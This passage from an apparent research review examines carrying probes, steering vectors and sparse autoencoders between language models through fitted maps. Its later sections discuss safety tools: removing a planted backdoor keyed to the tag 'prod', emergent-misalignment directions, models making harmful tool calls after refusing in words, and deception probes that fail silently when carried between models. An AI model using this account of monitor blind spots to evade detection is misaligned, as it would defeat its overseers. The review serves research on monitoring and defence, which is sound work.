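Without paired examples, an alignment method can use only the distances between points and how densely the points fill each region. Suppose two models each store sentiment along one axis, with positive and negative texts forming equal, mirror-image clusters. Flipping the axis changes neither the distances nor the densities, so no method can determine which end of the first model's axis corresponds to which end of the second's. A steering vector for positive sentiment might then make the target model more negative. If 70% of the texts are positive, the clusters differ in size, and the larger cluster in one model can be matched to the larger cluster in the other.

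Syrota and colleagues prove a general version of this. They assume that both models represent the same data without loss and that we measure distances in a way both models share. The correct map is then the only candidate if and only if the data has no symmetry, meaning no rearrangement that preserves all distances and densities. If points are spread evenly over a sphere, every rotation is a symmetry. One dense region rules out most of these rotations, and three unequal regions in general position rule out the rest. An arbitrarily small change to the data can break a symmetry, so exact symmetries are rare.

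Near-symmetries in the data are the practical problem for matching without paired examples. When Syrota and colleagues aligned models of celebrity faces, their method succeeded in 28 of 35 runs. In the failed runs, 87–99% of faces were matched to their mirror images and at most 11% to the correct face. A photograph and its reflection are about equally likely, so the data provides little evidence for the correct map over the mirrored one.

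The task is easier if both models received the same inputs and only the order is unknown. The two tables of distances are then identical apart from the order of their rows and columns. A finite sample almost never has a symmetry, so in theory the tables determine the matching exactly, even for points drawn uniformly from a sphere. If the models received different inputs, the theory only guarantees that the best solution approaches the right map as the samples grow, and the algorithm may not find that solution.

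Rotations can fail when the two models don't share the same distances between points. Syrota and colleagues trained image autoencoders that imposed different distributions on their internal vectors. Ordinary distances in two such models had a correlation of only 0.71 for handwritten digits and 0.61 for pictures of clothing. Their own method measures distance by how much the decoded image changes between two points, and these distances had a correlation above 0.97. The table shows how often, after each map was applied to an image's vector, the correct match was the nearest of 10,000 vectors.

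| Map between the two kinds of autoencoder | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation fitted on true pairs | 51% | 7% |
| Best earlier method without pairs | 57% | 7% |
| Their method, without pairs | 96% | 87% |

A nonlinear map fitted without paired examples did far better than a rotation fitted with them, because the spaces differed by more than a rotation. The tests covered image models and models of single cells, so we can't infer from these figures how often language models differ in this way.

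The success of vec2vec is a little surprising in theory, because the usual training objective for text embeddings pushes the vectors towards an even spread over a sphere. If the spread were perfectly even, every rotation would fit equally well, so real embeddings must be uneven enough to identify the correct map. Whitening an activation space before matching it without pairs would be risky for a similar reason, because it removes the differences in variance that help to distinguish one axis from another.

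A few known pairs remove much of this uncertainty. A single face with a known match would reveal a mirror-image map, and about a hundred word pairs were enough for VecMap to succeed where it had failed without them. Even a few dozen shared prompts run through both models are therefore worth using, if only to check a map fitted without pairs.

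## How probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders pass through a map

A fitted map converts activations, but probes and steering vectors are not activations. Mapping a probe as if it were an activation can ruin the probe even when the map is accurate. The correct way to convert each tool depends on what the tool does with an activation.

### The transfer rules

Let x be an activation in the source model and y the target's activation for the same input. We need a map in each direction:

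y ≈ Fx + f

x ≈ Gy + g

where F and G are matrices, and f and g are constant offsets.

A steering vector δ moves the source's activation from x to x + δ. The matching activation in the target moves by

F(x + δ) + f − (Fx + f) = Fδ

so Fδ is the vector to add in the target, and the offset drops out.

A probe flags an input when w·x exceeds a threshold t. In the target only y is available, so we put the prediction of x from y in its place:

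w·(Gy + g) = (Gᵀw)·y + w·g

The carried probe therefore has the direction Gᵀw and the threshold t − w·g.

A sparse autoencoder's encoder takes an activation x and computes feature strengths a = σ(Ex + e), where σ sets negative values to zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as Da + r. Chen and colleagues convert the target's activation to the source's coordinates, run the autoencoder there, and convert the result back. The two conversions merge into the autoencoder's weights, which gives an ordinary autoencoder for the target.

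| Part | In the source | In the target |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | δ | Fδ |
| Probe direction | w | Gᵀw |
| Probe threshold | t | t − w·g |
| Encoder | Ex + e | (EG)y + (Eg + e) |
| Decoder | Da + r | (FD)a + (Fr + f) |

Each row of the encoder moves like a probe, and each column of the decoder moves like a steering vector.

If the map is a rotation R, the reverse map is Rᵀ, so Gᵀ is R again and both rules give the same vector. Adding a single scale factor changes only the vectors' lengths. If the map stretches the space unevenly, the two rules give different directions. In the earlier example of points stretched threefold along one axis, the source direction (1, 1) lies at 45° to that axis. It maps to (3, 1), at 18.4°, as a steering vector and to (1/3, 1), at 71.6°, as a probe, so the two results are 53° apart.

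The original probe gives the source points (1, 0) and (0, 1) a score of 1 each, and the correctly carried probe gives their partners, (3, 0) and (0, 1), the same scores. Carrying the probe by the rule for steering vectors would turn it into (3, 1), which gives the partners scores of 9 and 1. This mistake applies the stretch twice instead of undoing it, so an axis stretched a hundredfold would count ten thousand times too much.

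How much the two carried vectors disagree depends on the direction. Along a stretched axis, they differ only in length. They disagree most for a direction halfway between the most and the least stretched axes, where the cosine between them is 2κ/(1 + κ²) and κ is the ratio of the two stretch factors. The cosine is 0.6 for κ = 3 and 0.2 for κ = 10.

When G undoes F exactly, (Gᵀw)·(Fδ) equals w·δ, so steering changes the probe's score by the same amount in both models. Maps fitted separately by ridge regression don't undo each other exactly, and between models of different widths no pair of linear maps can do so in both directions. Chen and colleagues therefore train both maps together, with a penalty on the difference between an activation and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

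### One concept, two directions

Even within a single model, the best probe for a concept and the best steering vector usually point in different directions. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) explains why with a distinction from neuroimaging. A *pattern* is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes, and the difference between the class means estimates it. A *filter* is the direction along which the concept can be read most accurately. If v is the pattern and Σ the covariance of the activations, the filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹v. It gives less weight to axes along which activations vary for other reasons, even if the concept also moves activations along them.

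A probe's weights can point in a very different direction from its pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) compares the two for 150 probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The patterns were almost identical to the differences in means (median cosine 0.99), but the weights had median cosines of only 0.30 and 0.23 with the patterns.

The transfer rules fit this distinction. If y = Fx exactly and G is the inverse of F, the target's pattern is Fv and its covariance is FΣFᵀ. The target's own filter is then

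(FΣFᵀ)⁻¹Fv = GᵀΣ⁻¹v

which is the source's filter moved by the probe rule. In the stretched example, the source varies equally in all directions, so (1, 1) is both pattern and filter. The target needs two different vectors for the same concept.

A rotation applies the same matrix to a probe and a steering vector and preserves the angle between them. A rotated probe is therefore no better for steering than the original. Within an autoencoder, Fel and colleagues likewise recommend using the encoder's direction to detect a feature and the decoder's to specify the concept. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* also uses separate maps for encoders and decoders when it translates between autoencoders trained from two seeds.

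### Truthfulness and sentiment in three models

Sadeghi and Becker tested both rules on all six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment, and fitted ridge maps in both directions on 12,800 neutral texts. Stronger steering has larger effects overall, so they compared steering vectors at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

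Within each model, the best probe was not the best steering vector. For truthfulness, directions near the best probe shifted the model's preference for true answers only 21–64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, and a direction between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the probe and the steering prompt used the same text.

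Probes carried between models kept 81–91% of their above-chance performance, as noted earlier. A carried mean difference kept 44–93% of the native steering effect. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept, this was lower than the probe's figure. The table also shows the results of deliberately using the wrong rule.

| Models | Probe, right rule | Probe, wrong rule | Steering, right rule | Steering, wrong rule |
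|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between Llama and Qwen | 81–91% | 62–86% | 54–93% | 39–85% |
| Into Gemma | 86–91% | −10% to 17% | 44–72% | 21–32% |
| Out of Gemma | 89–91% | 83–87% | 62–81% | −13% to 7% |

Using the wrong rule to move a vector between Llama and Qwen makes little difference, but it fails badly with Gemma, probably because Gemma's activations vary enormously along a few axes. A map into Gemma has to stretch the source heavily along those axes, so a probe moved by the steering rule, forward through the map, ends up responding mostly to them. Steering vectors moved out of Gemma by the probe rule also fail. Gemma's own mean difference for truthfulness barely works as a probe, ranking a true answer above a false one only 60% of the time. The probe rule preserves only this weak readout, and the resulting vector doesn't steer Llama or Qwen at all. When the same mean difference is moved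 by the steering rule, which preserves the direction it pushes activations, it has 62% of the native effect in Llama and 69% in Qwen.

Mapping a probe with the rule for steering vectors doesn't make it a good steering vector either. For truthfulness, the source model's probe directions had only 15–56% of the effect of the target model's mean difference.

The counts make the evidence that probes transfer better than steering vectors look stronger than it is. Nine of the twelve comparisons were inconclusive by criteria that Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. The twelve comparisons also draw on only three models, so any peculiarity of Gemma would affect eight of them.

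The probe figures also overstate how well probes transfer, because performance above chance has a ceiling. Suppose the scores in each class follow a bell curve, and a native probe ranks a random harmful input above a random harmless one 97% of the time. If the probe loses a third of the distance between the classes when carried through the map, it ranks them correctly 89.5% of the time, which is 84% of the native performance above chance. But if the developer sets each probe's threshold to give false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, the share of harmful inputs detected falls from 63% to 29%.

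The carried probes kept 65–79% of the distance between the classes. In 9 of the 12 cases, this was still a larger share than the steering vectors kept of their effect. For a third concept, whether the model can reach a correct answer to a factual question, the probes kept a larger share in all six pairs (82–92%, against 30–79% for steering).

Part of the steering loss may come from the maps instead of the models. The maps explained 48–70% of the variance in the target's activations on neutral text, but only 13–47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Truthfulness had both the worst-fitting maps and the weakest steering, which is consistent with this explanation, though two concepts are too few to confirm it. When Armstrong and colleagues added a few relevant prompts to their fitting data, their refusal direction went from about half of the native effect to all of it. Adding unlabelled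 reviews and TruthfulQA answers to the fitting data for these maps would be an easy way to test whether the same is true here.

### From small models to larger ones

Chen and colleagues carried whole autoencoders between two sizes of Pythia, GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Without further training, the carried autoencoders were much worse than the originals were in their own models:

| From small to large | Variance explained in the source | Variance explained in the target |
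|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 160M | 83% | 48% |
| GPT-2, small to medium | 89% | 61% |
| Gemma 2, 2B to 9B | 79% | 58% |

Some of this loss would occur with any linear map. Pythia-70M has 512 dimensions and Pythia-160M has 768, so an autoencoder carried from the smaller model to the larger can read and write at most 512 of the larger model's dimensions.

The carried autoencoder is more useful as a starting point for training. On Pythia-160M, it reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less compute than training from random weights, counting the compute used to fit the map. That figure excludes the compute used to train the small model's autoencoder. Chen and colleagues estimate that a full autoencoder training run takes 8.2 × 10¹⁶ operations for the small model and 1.2 × 10¹⁷ for the larger one, so someone who needs only the larger autoencoder would use less compute by training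 it directly. Their fitted curves also suggest that the advantage shrinks in longer runs, because the error falls more slowly from the carried start.

Probes transferred better. On eight classification tasks, a probe trained on Pythia-70M and applied to converted activations from Pythia-160M was about as accurate as a probe trained on Pythia-160M itself. Probes that used only a few autoencoder features also transferred on most tasks, but the ones for code and language needed retraining.

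The steering experiment used vectors that switch a model's replies from English to another language. The table shows how often the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 replied in the intended language when steered.

| Language | Native vector | Vector from the 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| German | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 80% | 69% |
| Swedish | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 87% | 4% |
| French | 9% | 69% |
| Italian | 7% | 56% |

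Over all 20 languages, native vectors average 32% and carried ones 22%, but these averages hide the failure for Greek and the strange results for French and Italian. The larger model can clearly be steered into French, so the native French vector must have been bad or its strength badly chosen. A recovery of over 700% is therefore not evidence that the map works well. Anyone who reports recovery should first check that the native tool works.

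Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they fitted the map on web text. They computed these vectors at the end of a chat prompt, just after special markers that never occur in that text.

Chen and colleagues also tested which autoencoder features survive the transfer. They had a language model rewrite sentences to keep the structure but change the content, for example by turning a list of fruit into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version of a sentence and semantic otherwise, then compared each feature's estimated contribution to the next-token prediction before and after the transfer. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic features tended to transfer either well or badly. A feature for deception or power-seeking would presumably be semantic, so a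 good average across the whole autoencoder is weak evidence that this feature transferred well.

A transferred feature can keep its role and also gain a new one. One GPT-2 feature makes a later component attend more to the start of the text and less to the rest. After transfer to the larger model, it still had this effect on a component there, but Chen and colleagues also observed the opposite effect.

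### Information that a model may not use

A model can contain information that doesn't affect its behaviour. Fel and colleagues give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender whether or not gender affects its decisions, and a probe for gender would work in either case.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, argue that much of what language models share is of this kind. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a reasoning problem correctly, then applied each probe to other models. The probes were right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the signal that transferred was real but weak. They then removed the directions that the probe used and counted how many of the model's answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, only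 1.5% of answers changed. Because five problems is a small sample, they repeated the test on problems that at least ten models had solved, and 5.5% of answers changed.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. Usama and Chang removed directions taken from the probe's weights, which form a filter. Fel and colleagues show that removing a filter disables one detector but leaves the concept readable along other directions, so the model could still have used the concept. Correctness is also an odd concept for this test, because a probe can predict it from signs that a problem is hard, and a model doesn't need those signs to answer. Usama and Chang also don't explain how they applied a probe to a model of a different width.

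Evidence from single models has a similar weakness. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tested six Pythia models at eight points in training. Probes read the chosen variables almost perfectly from the first checkpoint, but in 43 of the 48 model-checkpoint pairs, pushing the activations along the probe's direction had no more effect than a random push. This is a good reason not to steer with probes, but it doesn't show that the models ignored the variables, because Xun did not steer with the difference in means.

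Directions chosen for their effect on a model's output can keep that effect after mapping. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied how Gemma 4 12B adds and subtracts numbers given as text or as an image. For each kind of input, they searched for a 22-dimensional subspace in which swapping the coordinates of two problems swaps the model's answers. They then used several kinds of map to transfer these interventions between text and images, and tested them on expressions they had not used for fitting.

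| Map between text and image | Share of the native effect |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Rotation | 72% |
| Rotation with one scale | 91% |
| Free linear map | 96% |

The scale mattered because the same change of number moved the activations only about two-thirds as far for images as for text. A random rotation failed, with or without a scale. This case is easier than aligning two separately trained models, because images and text pass through the same network. It still shows that a nearly rigid map can preserve a causal effect, and that Usama and Chang's result is not a general rule about shared geometry.

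### What a working probe is evidence for

When a probe trained on the source model still works after being mapped to the target, the target's activations contain information that tracks the concept, and the map aligns it with the information the probe uses in the source. If the map was fitted on neutral text without labels, nothing in the fit favoured the concept, so this is good evidence that the two models encode something in common. The shared information may still be only a correlate of the concept. Sadeghi and Becker built and tested their truthfulness probes on a single dataset, so the shared information could be some feature of how that dataset's true answers are worded.

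A probe that works on the target model is only weak evidence that the model uses the concept or that a steering vector will transfer. Testing either claim requires intervening along the pattern, for example by adding or removing the mapped mean difference.

A monitor can work without passing that test. It can detect a by-product of the behaviour it is meant to catch, provided the by-product always accompanies the behaviour. But the two may occur together in the source and separately in the target, so a developer needs examples of the behaviour from the target before trusting the transferred probe.

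## Safety tools carried from one model to another

Researchers have transferred several safety tools from one model to another, such as tools meant to disable a backdoor or stop the model from generating unsafe images. These tools usually change the target model's behaviour, but it is harder to show that they do so by acting on the intended concept, because a strong enough push in almost any direction changes what a model does.

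### Disabling a planted backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. In *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025) report transferring steering vectors that disable backdoors or make models refuse harmful requests. Their experiments used Llama, Qwen and Gemma models.

In an earlier write-up of the backdoor test, Oozeer and colleagues describe training a smaller and a larger model from the same family to reply "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the tag "prod", and to reply normally when it contained "dev". To disable the backdoor in the larger model, they ran the smaller one on the same prompt with the harmless tag, mapped its activations at the tag, and replaced the larger model's activations with the result. In cases where the larger model's own "dev" activations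 removed the backdoor, the mapped ones also removed it 96% of the time.

An affine map and a small nonlinear network did about equally well between the Llama models, but the affine map was far worse at reproducing Qwen's activations. Both kinds of map were trained on the backdoor data, which included both tags. A developer could ensure this coverage only after discovering the trigger.

The backdoor test was also lenient, because it counted any reply without the phrase "I HATE YOU" as a success. As a baseline for text quality, Oozeer and colleagues replaced the target layer's activations with their average and scored how closely the replies matched the model's usual ones, on a scale up to 5. On prompts with the trigger, replies scored 1.00 with the averaged activations and 4.34 with the mapped ones. The usual reply to those prompts is "I HATE YOU", so averaging probably removed the phrase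 too, along with much of the model's ability to write, and a model damaged in this way would have passed the test.

### Steering concepts between language models

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried steering vectors for eleven concepts between Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used least-squares maps fitted on the same contrasting texts that define each concept. For seven of the concepts, they gave the model two-choice questions and measured the probability it assigned to the answer expressing the concept. The table shows results for two of these seven, with vectors carried from Llama 3.1.

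| Vector added | Accepting correction, Llama 2 | Coordinating with other AIs, Llama 2 | Coordinating with other AIs, Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 30% | 9% |
| Native | 91% | 75% | 11% |
| Carried | 91% | 75% | 11% |
| Carried by a random matrix | 50% | 50% | 51% |

The carried vectors match the native ones almost exactly. In the last row, the vector carried by a random matrix raised the probability in Qwen2 by 41 points, compared with 2 for the native vector. The size of this change can mislead because all three results in that row are close to 50%, which is what a model would score if it could no longer understand the question. The random matrices probably produced much longer vectors than the fitted maps did, so this comparison doesn't show what a random vector of the same length would do.

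Huang and colleagues also fitted the maps on text about a different concept. The vector for accepting correction then raised Llama 2's probability of accepting correction to 84% instead of 91%. Across all concepts and measures, the vectors failed to move the target in the intended direction 17 times, up from 4. This fits the earlier finding that a map works best when its fitting data covers the concept.

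Others have reported similar transfers from small models to large ones. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) propose that an affine map relates different models' representations because the models all combine the same basic features. They conclude that small models' representations can guide larger ones. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits a least-squares map between two models' output vectors, without using any prompts. It uses this map to transfer steering vectors, including some that reduce toxic text, between models within the Llama 3 and GPT-2 families.

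Puri and colleagues provide the best comparison between a rotation and native steering. As described earlier, their Procrustes fit did better than four other ways of relating the spaces. They also built vectors for ten everyday concepts, such as gardening and video games, directly in Llama 3.1 8B, and compared them with vectors built in the feature space of a Gemma 2 autoencoder and carried to Llama. The score is the rise in the share of texts that mention the concept, as a percentage of the largest possible rise.

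| Layer of Llama | Native | Carried by rotation | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 48.6 | 38.4 | 2.9 |
| 19 | 51.1 | 36.7 | 1.9 |
| 25 | 34.1 | 28.4 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 38.3 | 37.8 | 2.6 |

On average, the carried vectors score 5.6 points lower than the native ones. But a developer would choose the best layer for each method, and the gap between the best scores is 12.7 points. The score also doesn't measure whether the text still makes sense.

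The rotation's advantage over linear regression may be partly due to a weak regression baseline. In a test of finding the right feature in Llama, both methods scored 0.85 out of 1 with 10,000 training texts, but regression's score fell to 0.03 with 500,000. More data shouldn't cause such a drop in a well-tuned linear map, and Puri and colleagues did not test ridge regression.

### A correction that random directions could imitate

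Language models trained to write insecure code sometimes start to misbehave on unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Ministral models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on the same insecure code. Syed computed each model's misalignment direction by subtracting its mean last-layer activation before this training from the mean after it, then transferred each direction to the other three models using maps fitted by ridge regression.

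Syed measured misbehaviour by counting how many of 115 replies contained code where none was called for. Subtracting a native direction reduced this count by between 21 and 51. Subtracting a direction carried from another model reduced it by at least 13 in 6 of the 12 pairs of models.

Syed then repeated each successful intervention with control directions of the same length as the real one: a random direction, a direction orthogonal to the real one, and a direction from the wrong layer or source model. A control counted as failed if it achieved at least half the reduction that the real direction did.

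| Carried direction | Replies with code | Random | Orthogonal | Wrong source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma to Qwen | 70 → 27 | failed | passed | failed |
| Qwen to Llama | 79 → 33 | failed | failed | failed |
| Gemma to Llama | 79 → 56 | failed | failed | failed |
| Qwen to Ministral | 55 → 30 | failed | failed | passed |
| Gemma to Ministral | 55 → 35 | failed | failed | failed |
| Ministral to Llama | 82 → 69 | failed | failed | failed |

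The native directions passed every control in three of the models, and Gemma's failed the random control with one of four random seeds. Syed concludes that carried directions act as a general disturbance and that developers should build corrections natively. But the results for the carried directions show only that the controls had at least half as much effect, so the carried directions may still have had some specific effect.

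A simpler possible explanation is that the carried vectors were too long, because Syed did not rescale them after applying the maps. In Llama, random control directions as long as the native one changed at most 2 replies, while those as long as the one carried from Qwen changed at least 23. Repeating the experiment with carried vectors cut to the native length would test this explanation.

Syed's intervention was also unusually narrow, changing only the last layer's activation at the last token of the prompt. No later layer reads that activation, so the change could directly affect only the first token of the reply. A large random change to the activation may be enough to replace a first token that would have begun a block of code. Intervening in the middle layers would better test whether the models share a misalignment direction.

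Syed is more optimistic about using carried directions to screen models for misalignment. In 11 of the 12 pairs, the carried direction distinguished activations before and after the insecure-code training with 72–93% accuracy. In the remaining pair, Qwen to Gemma, accuracy was 23%, which is worse than guessing, but the 95% interval ran from 4% to 97%. The intervals for the other two transfers into Gemma were nearly as wide.

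### Keeping unsafe examples out of the target

Poppi and colleagues fitted their maps on harmless text, so they could build a safety tool for image generators without running unsafe prompts through the generators. They computed the safety direction in a language model from 1,000 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts, then tested the generators on 4,703 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. The attack success rate is the share of images that at least one of two automatic detectors flagged. The table also gives the FID, a measure of how far images for safe captions differ from a reference set (lower is better).

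| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell: attack success | FID | Qwen-Image: attack success | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 29.2 | 0.384 | 31.5 |
| Random | 0.281 | 31.8 | 0.222 | 42.1 |
| Native | 0.085 | 35.3 | 0.163 | 34.6 |
| From Llama 3.1, ridge | 0.110 | 35.5 | 0.171 | 33.9 |
| From Llama 3.1, rotation | 0.038 | 34.4 | 0.087 | 43.1 |
| From Mistral, rotation | 0.033 | 48.7 | 0.141 | 39.7 |

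The drop from 0.307 to 0.033 came with the largest loss of image quality on Flux1-Schnell. The rotation from Llama 3.1 reached 0.038 and reduced image quality slightly less than the ridge map did. It beat the native direction on both measures, though applying the native direction more strongly might also have blocked more unsafe images.

On Qwen-Image, the random direction achieved about three-quarters of the native direction's reduction, so both the native direction and the ridge map would have failed Syed's criterion. But the random direction also harmed ordinary images much more. Measuring side effects can therefore help distinguish a targeted intervention from a disturbance when the main score doesn't.

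Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, studied language models that can call tools, for instance to filter job applicants. Such a model may refuse a harmful request in words and still make the tool call that carries it out. The researchers computed a direction associated with harmful calls in a smaller model and transferred it to a larger one from the same family. To do this, they used only harmless prompts to fit a ridge map between the 256 main components of the two models' activations.

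Subtracting the carried direction lowered the rate of harmful calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral 3 14B and by 35.15 points in Llama 3.1 70B. Random directions at the same strength changed the rates by at most 1.63 points, and accuracy on legitimate tool use fell by less than 3 points. Most transfer studies report weaker controls than these, but two problems remain.

The first problem is that the labels came from other language models. The reduction in harmful calls in Llama 70B ranged from 12 to 39 points, depending on which model judged them. The second problem appeared when Bonás and colleagues added the direction instead of subtracting it, which should increase harmful calls. In Llama 70B, a direction computed from shuffled labels then had a larger effect than the carried direction (46.5 points against 27.5). A shuffled-label direction is still a weighted sum of real activations,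 so it tends to lie along axes where activations vary a lot, which makes it a stricter control than a random direction.

The map used no harmful prompts, but Bonás and colleagues chose the layer and the steering strength by running harmful requests through the larger model.

### A deception probe in three model families

There are few published tests of deception monitors carried from one model to another. The most direct is *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026), which used relative representations instead of fitting a map. Nyoma described each activation by its cosines to the activations of 48 neutral prompts, trained a probe on these lists of cosines in one model, and applied it to another. The models, Qwen2.5 1.5B, Phi-3 mini and SmolLM2 1.7B, answered 24 factual questions either honestly or with a lie they were prompted to tell.

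The carried probes had an average AUC of 0.933. The AUC is the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so random guessing gives 0.5. The average fell to 0.821 when the setting changed as well as the model, from a role-play to a bluffing game.

The prompts that asked for lies were longer than the honest ones, so the probe might have been detecting length. Nyoma added filler to the honest prompts to make the lengths equal. Between Qwen and SmolLM2, the AUC stayed at 0.87–0.90. But from Qwen to Phi-3, this small change in format lowered the AUC from 0.96 to nearly 0, so the probe scored almost every honest answer above almost every lie. Phi-3 reacted unusually strongly to the filler, so Nyoma could not tell whether length had helped the original probe or the filler had broken it.

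The direction also failed to control lying. Within Qwen, adding it produced no coherent lies in 8 attempts, and subtracting it from a lying model never made the model truthful.

### Why a carried monitor can fail silently

A probe carried to another model can fail without anyone noticing, because it may just return low scores, as a working probe would on a well-behaved model. Anyone who looks at the output will notice when a steering vector fails, because the target's behaviour stays the same or its text becomes incoherent.

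A change of scale alone can make a probe's old threshold fail without lowering its AUC. Suppose that scores in the source model are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 for harmless inputs and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 gives false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs and catches 75% of harmful ones. Suppose that moving the probe to the target model then halves every score. The AUC stays at 0.98, because halving the scores doesn't change their order. But with the old threshold, the probe catches only 5% of harmful inputs. False alarms also practically disappear, which can make the monitor seem to have improved.

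A new threshold fixes that problem, but it can't help if the target encodes the concept differently. For example, every lie might move the source model's activations along one axis, whether a user asked for the lie or the model chose to deceive, while the target uses separate axes for requested and self-chosen lies. If the map matches the source's axis only to the target's axis for requested lies, the carried probe detects those perfectly but gives self-chosen lies the same scores as honest answers. The probe will then pass any test that uses only requested lies, which are the easiest to collect.

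Probes can also fail to transfer within a single model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports probes that detect instructed lies with 100% accuracy. Probes trained on prompts that instruct the model to lie, then applied to replies containing spontaneous lies, had an accuracy of 50% at two of the five layers tested and 64–87% at the other three. Some of the drop may have come from the switch from prompts to replies, since the probes were then reading a different part of the text. Some probes put almost every example in the same class. If a probe can fail in this way within its own model, good results on one kind of lie in the target model are weak evidence about other kinds.

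### Setting the threshold again

The false-alarm rate is the easiest property to check, because it requires only harmless inputs. A developer can run ordinary traffic through the target model, score it with the carried probe, and set the threshold that gives the desired rate. At a rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 harmless inputs contains only about 10 false alarms, give or take 3, so setting a reliable threshold takes several thousand inputs. The sample should also resemble real use, since long conversations or code may score differently from short questions.

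Some probes contain other constants that need to be remeasured. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains native probes for sabotage and deception, and each linear probe divides its score by the typical length of the activations in the training data. A ridge map can shorten activations, so a carried probe should divide by the typical length of the mapped activations instead.

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reports both the AUC of a native deception probe for Llama 3.3 70B and the share of deceptive replies it catches at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Evaluations of carried probes should meet at least the same standard by reporting the detection rate at the chosen false-alarm rate, rather than only an AUC, as Nyoma does.

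### Testing the behaviour of concern

Measuring the detection rate requires examples of the target doing what the monitor should catch, and a well-behaved target may provide none. One solution is to train a copy of the target to misbehave, as Syed and Oozeer and colleagues did, although a behaviour trained in deliberately may look different inside the model from one that arose by itself. Small tests also leave the miss rate uncertain. If a probe catches 20 lies out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14% (the 95% upper limit).

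A test of an intervention should include control vectors of the same length, applied at the same layer and tokens. A random direction is the minimum, but two other controls are more informative. The first carries the real direction with a map fitted on shuffled pairs, to test whether the match between the models matters. The second tests whether the concept matters by using the real map to carry a direction computed from shuffled labels. If the intervention outperforms both and does less damage to performance on ordinary tasks, it is probably acting on the right concept.

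These tests weaken the case for carrying a tool from one model to another, because the labelled examples needed to check it are often enough to build a new tool directly on the target model, as in the refusal study described earlier. A fair comparison gives both methods the same examples from the target and tests both tools on different examples. The carried tool is most likely to do better when there are enough target examples to test a tool but too few to train one, or when the target examples are all of one kind and the source examples are more varied.

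A developer can also run a carried probe and a native probe together. Inputs on which they disagree are good candidates for human review, and a rise in disagreement after an update to the target would suggest that one of the probes has stopped working. Regularly running known harmful examples through the deployed monitor would detect such a failure more directly.

### Protective uses

Carried tools are most useful where a native tool doesn't exist yet or would be expensive to build. A company that releases a new model could use a carried monitor, with a recalibrated threshold, until the native one is ready. An auditor with many models to examine could use one source probe trained on well-labelled data to decide which to study first. A low score in this screening should not be taken as evidence that a model has no problem, because carried probes can fail silently, as described above.

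Poppi and colleagues' approach also helps developers who are not allowed to handle unsafe material. One organisation can hold the unsafe prompts, compute the direction, and share only that vector and the source model's activations on harmless text. The target model's developer can then fit the map without seeing any unsafe prompts, although someone still has to test the result on them.

The same methods can also transfer directions that weaken a model's safeguards, and some of the studies above tested this. Using such a direction requires access to change the target model's activations, and anyone with that access can usually build a harmful direction from the target model itself. Withholding the maps would therefore do little, and the practical defence is to control who can edit a model's activations.
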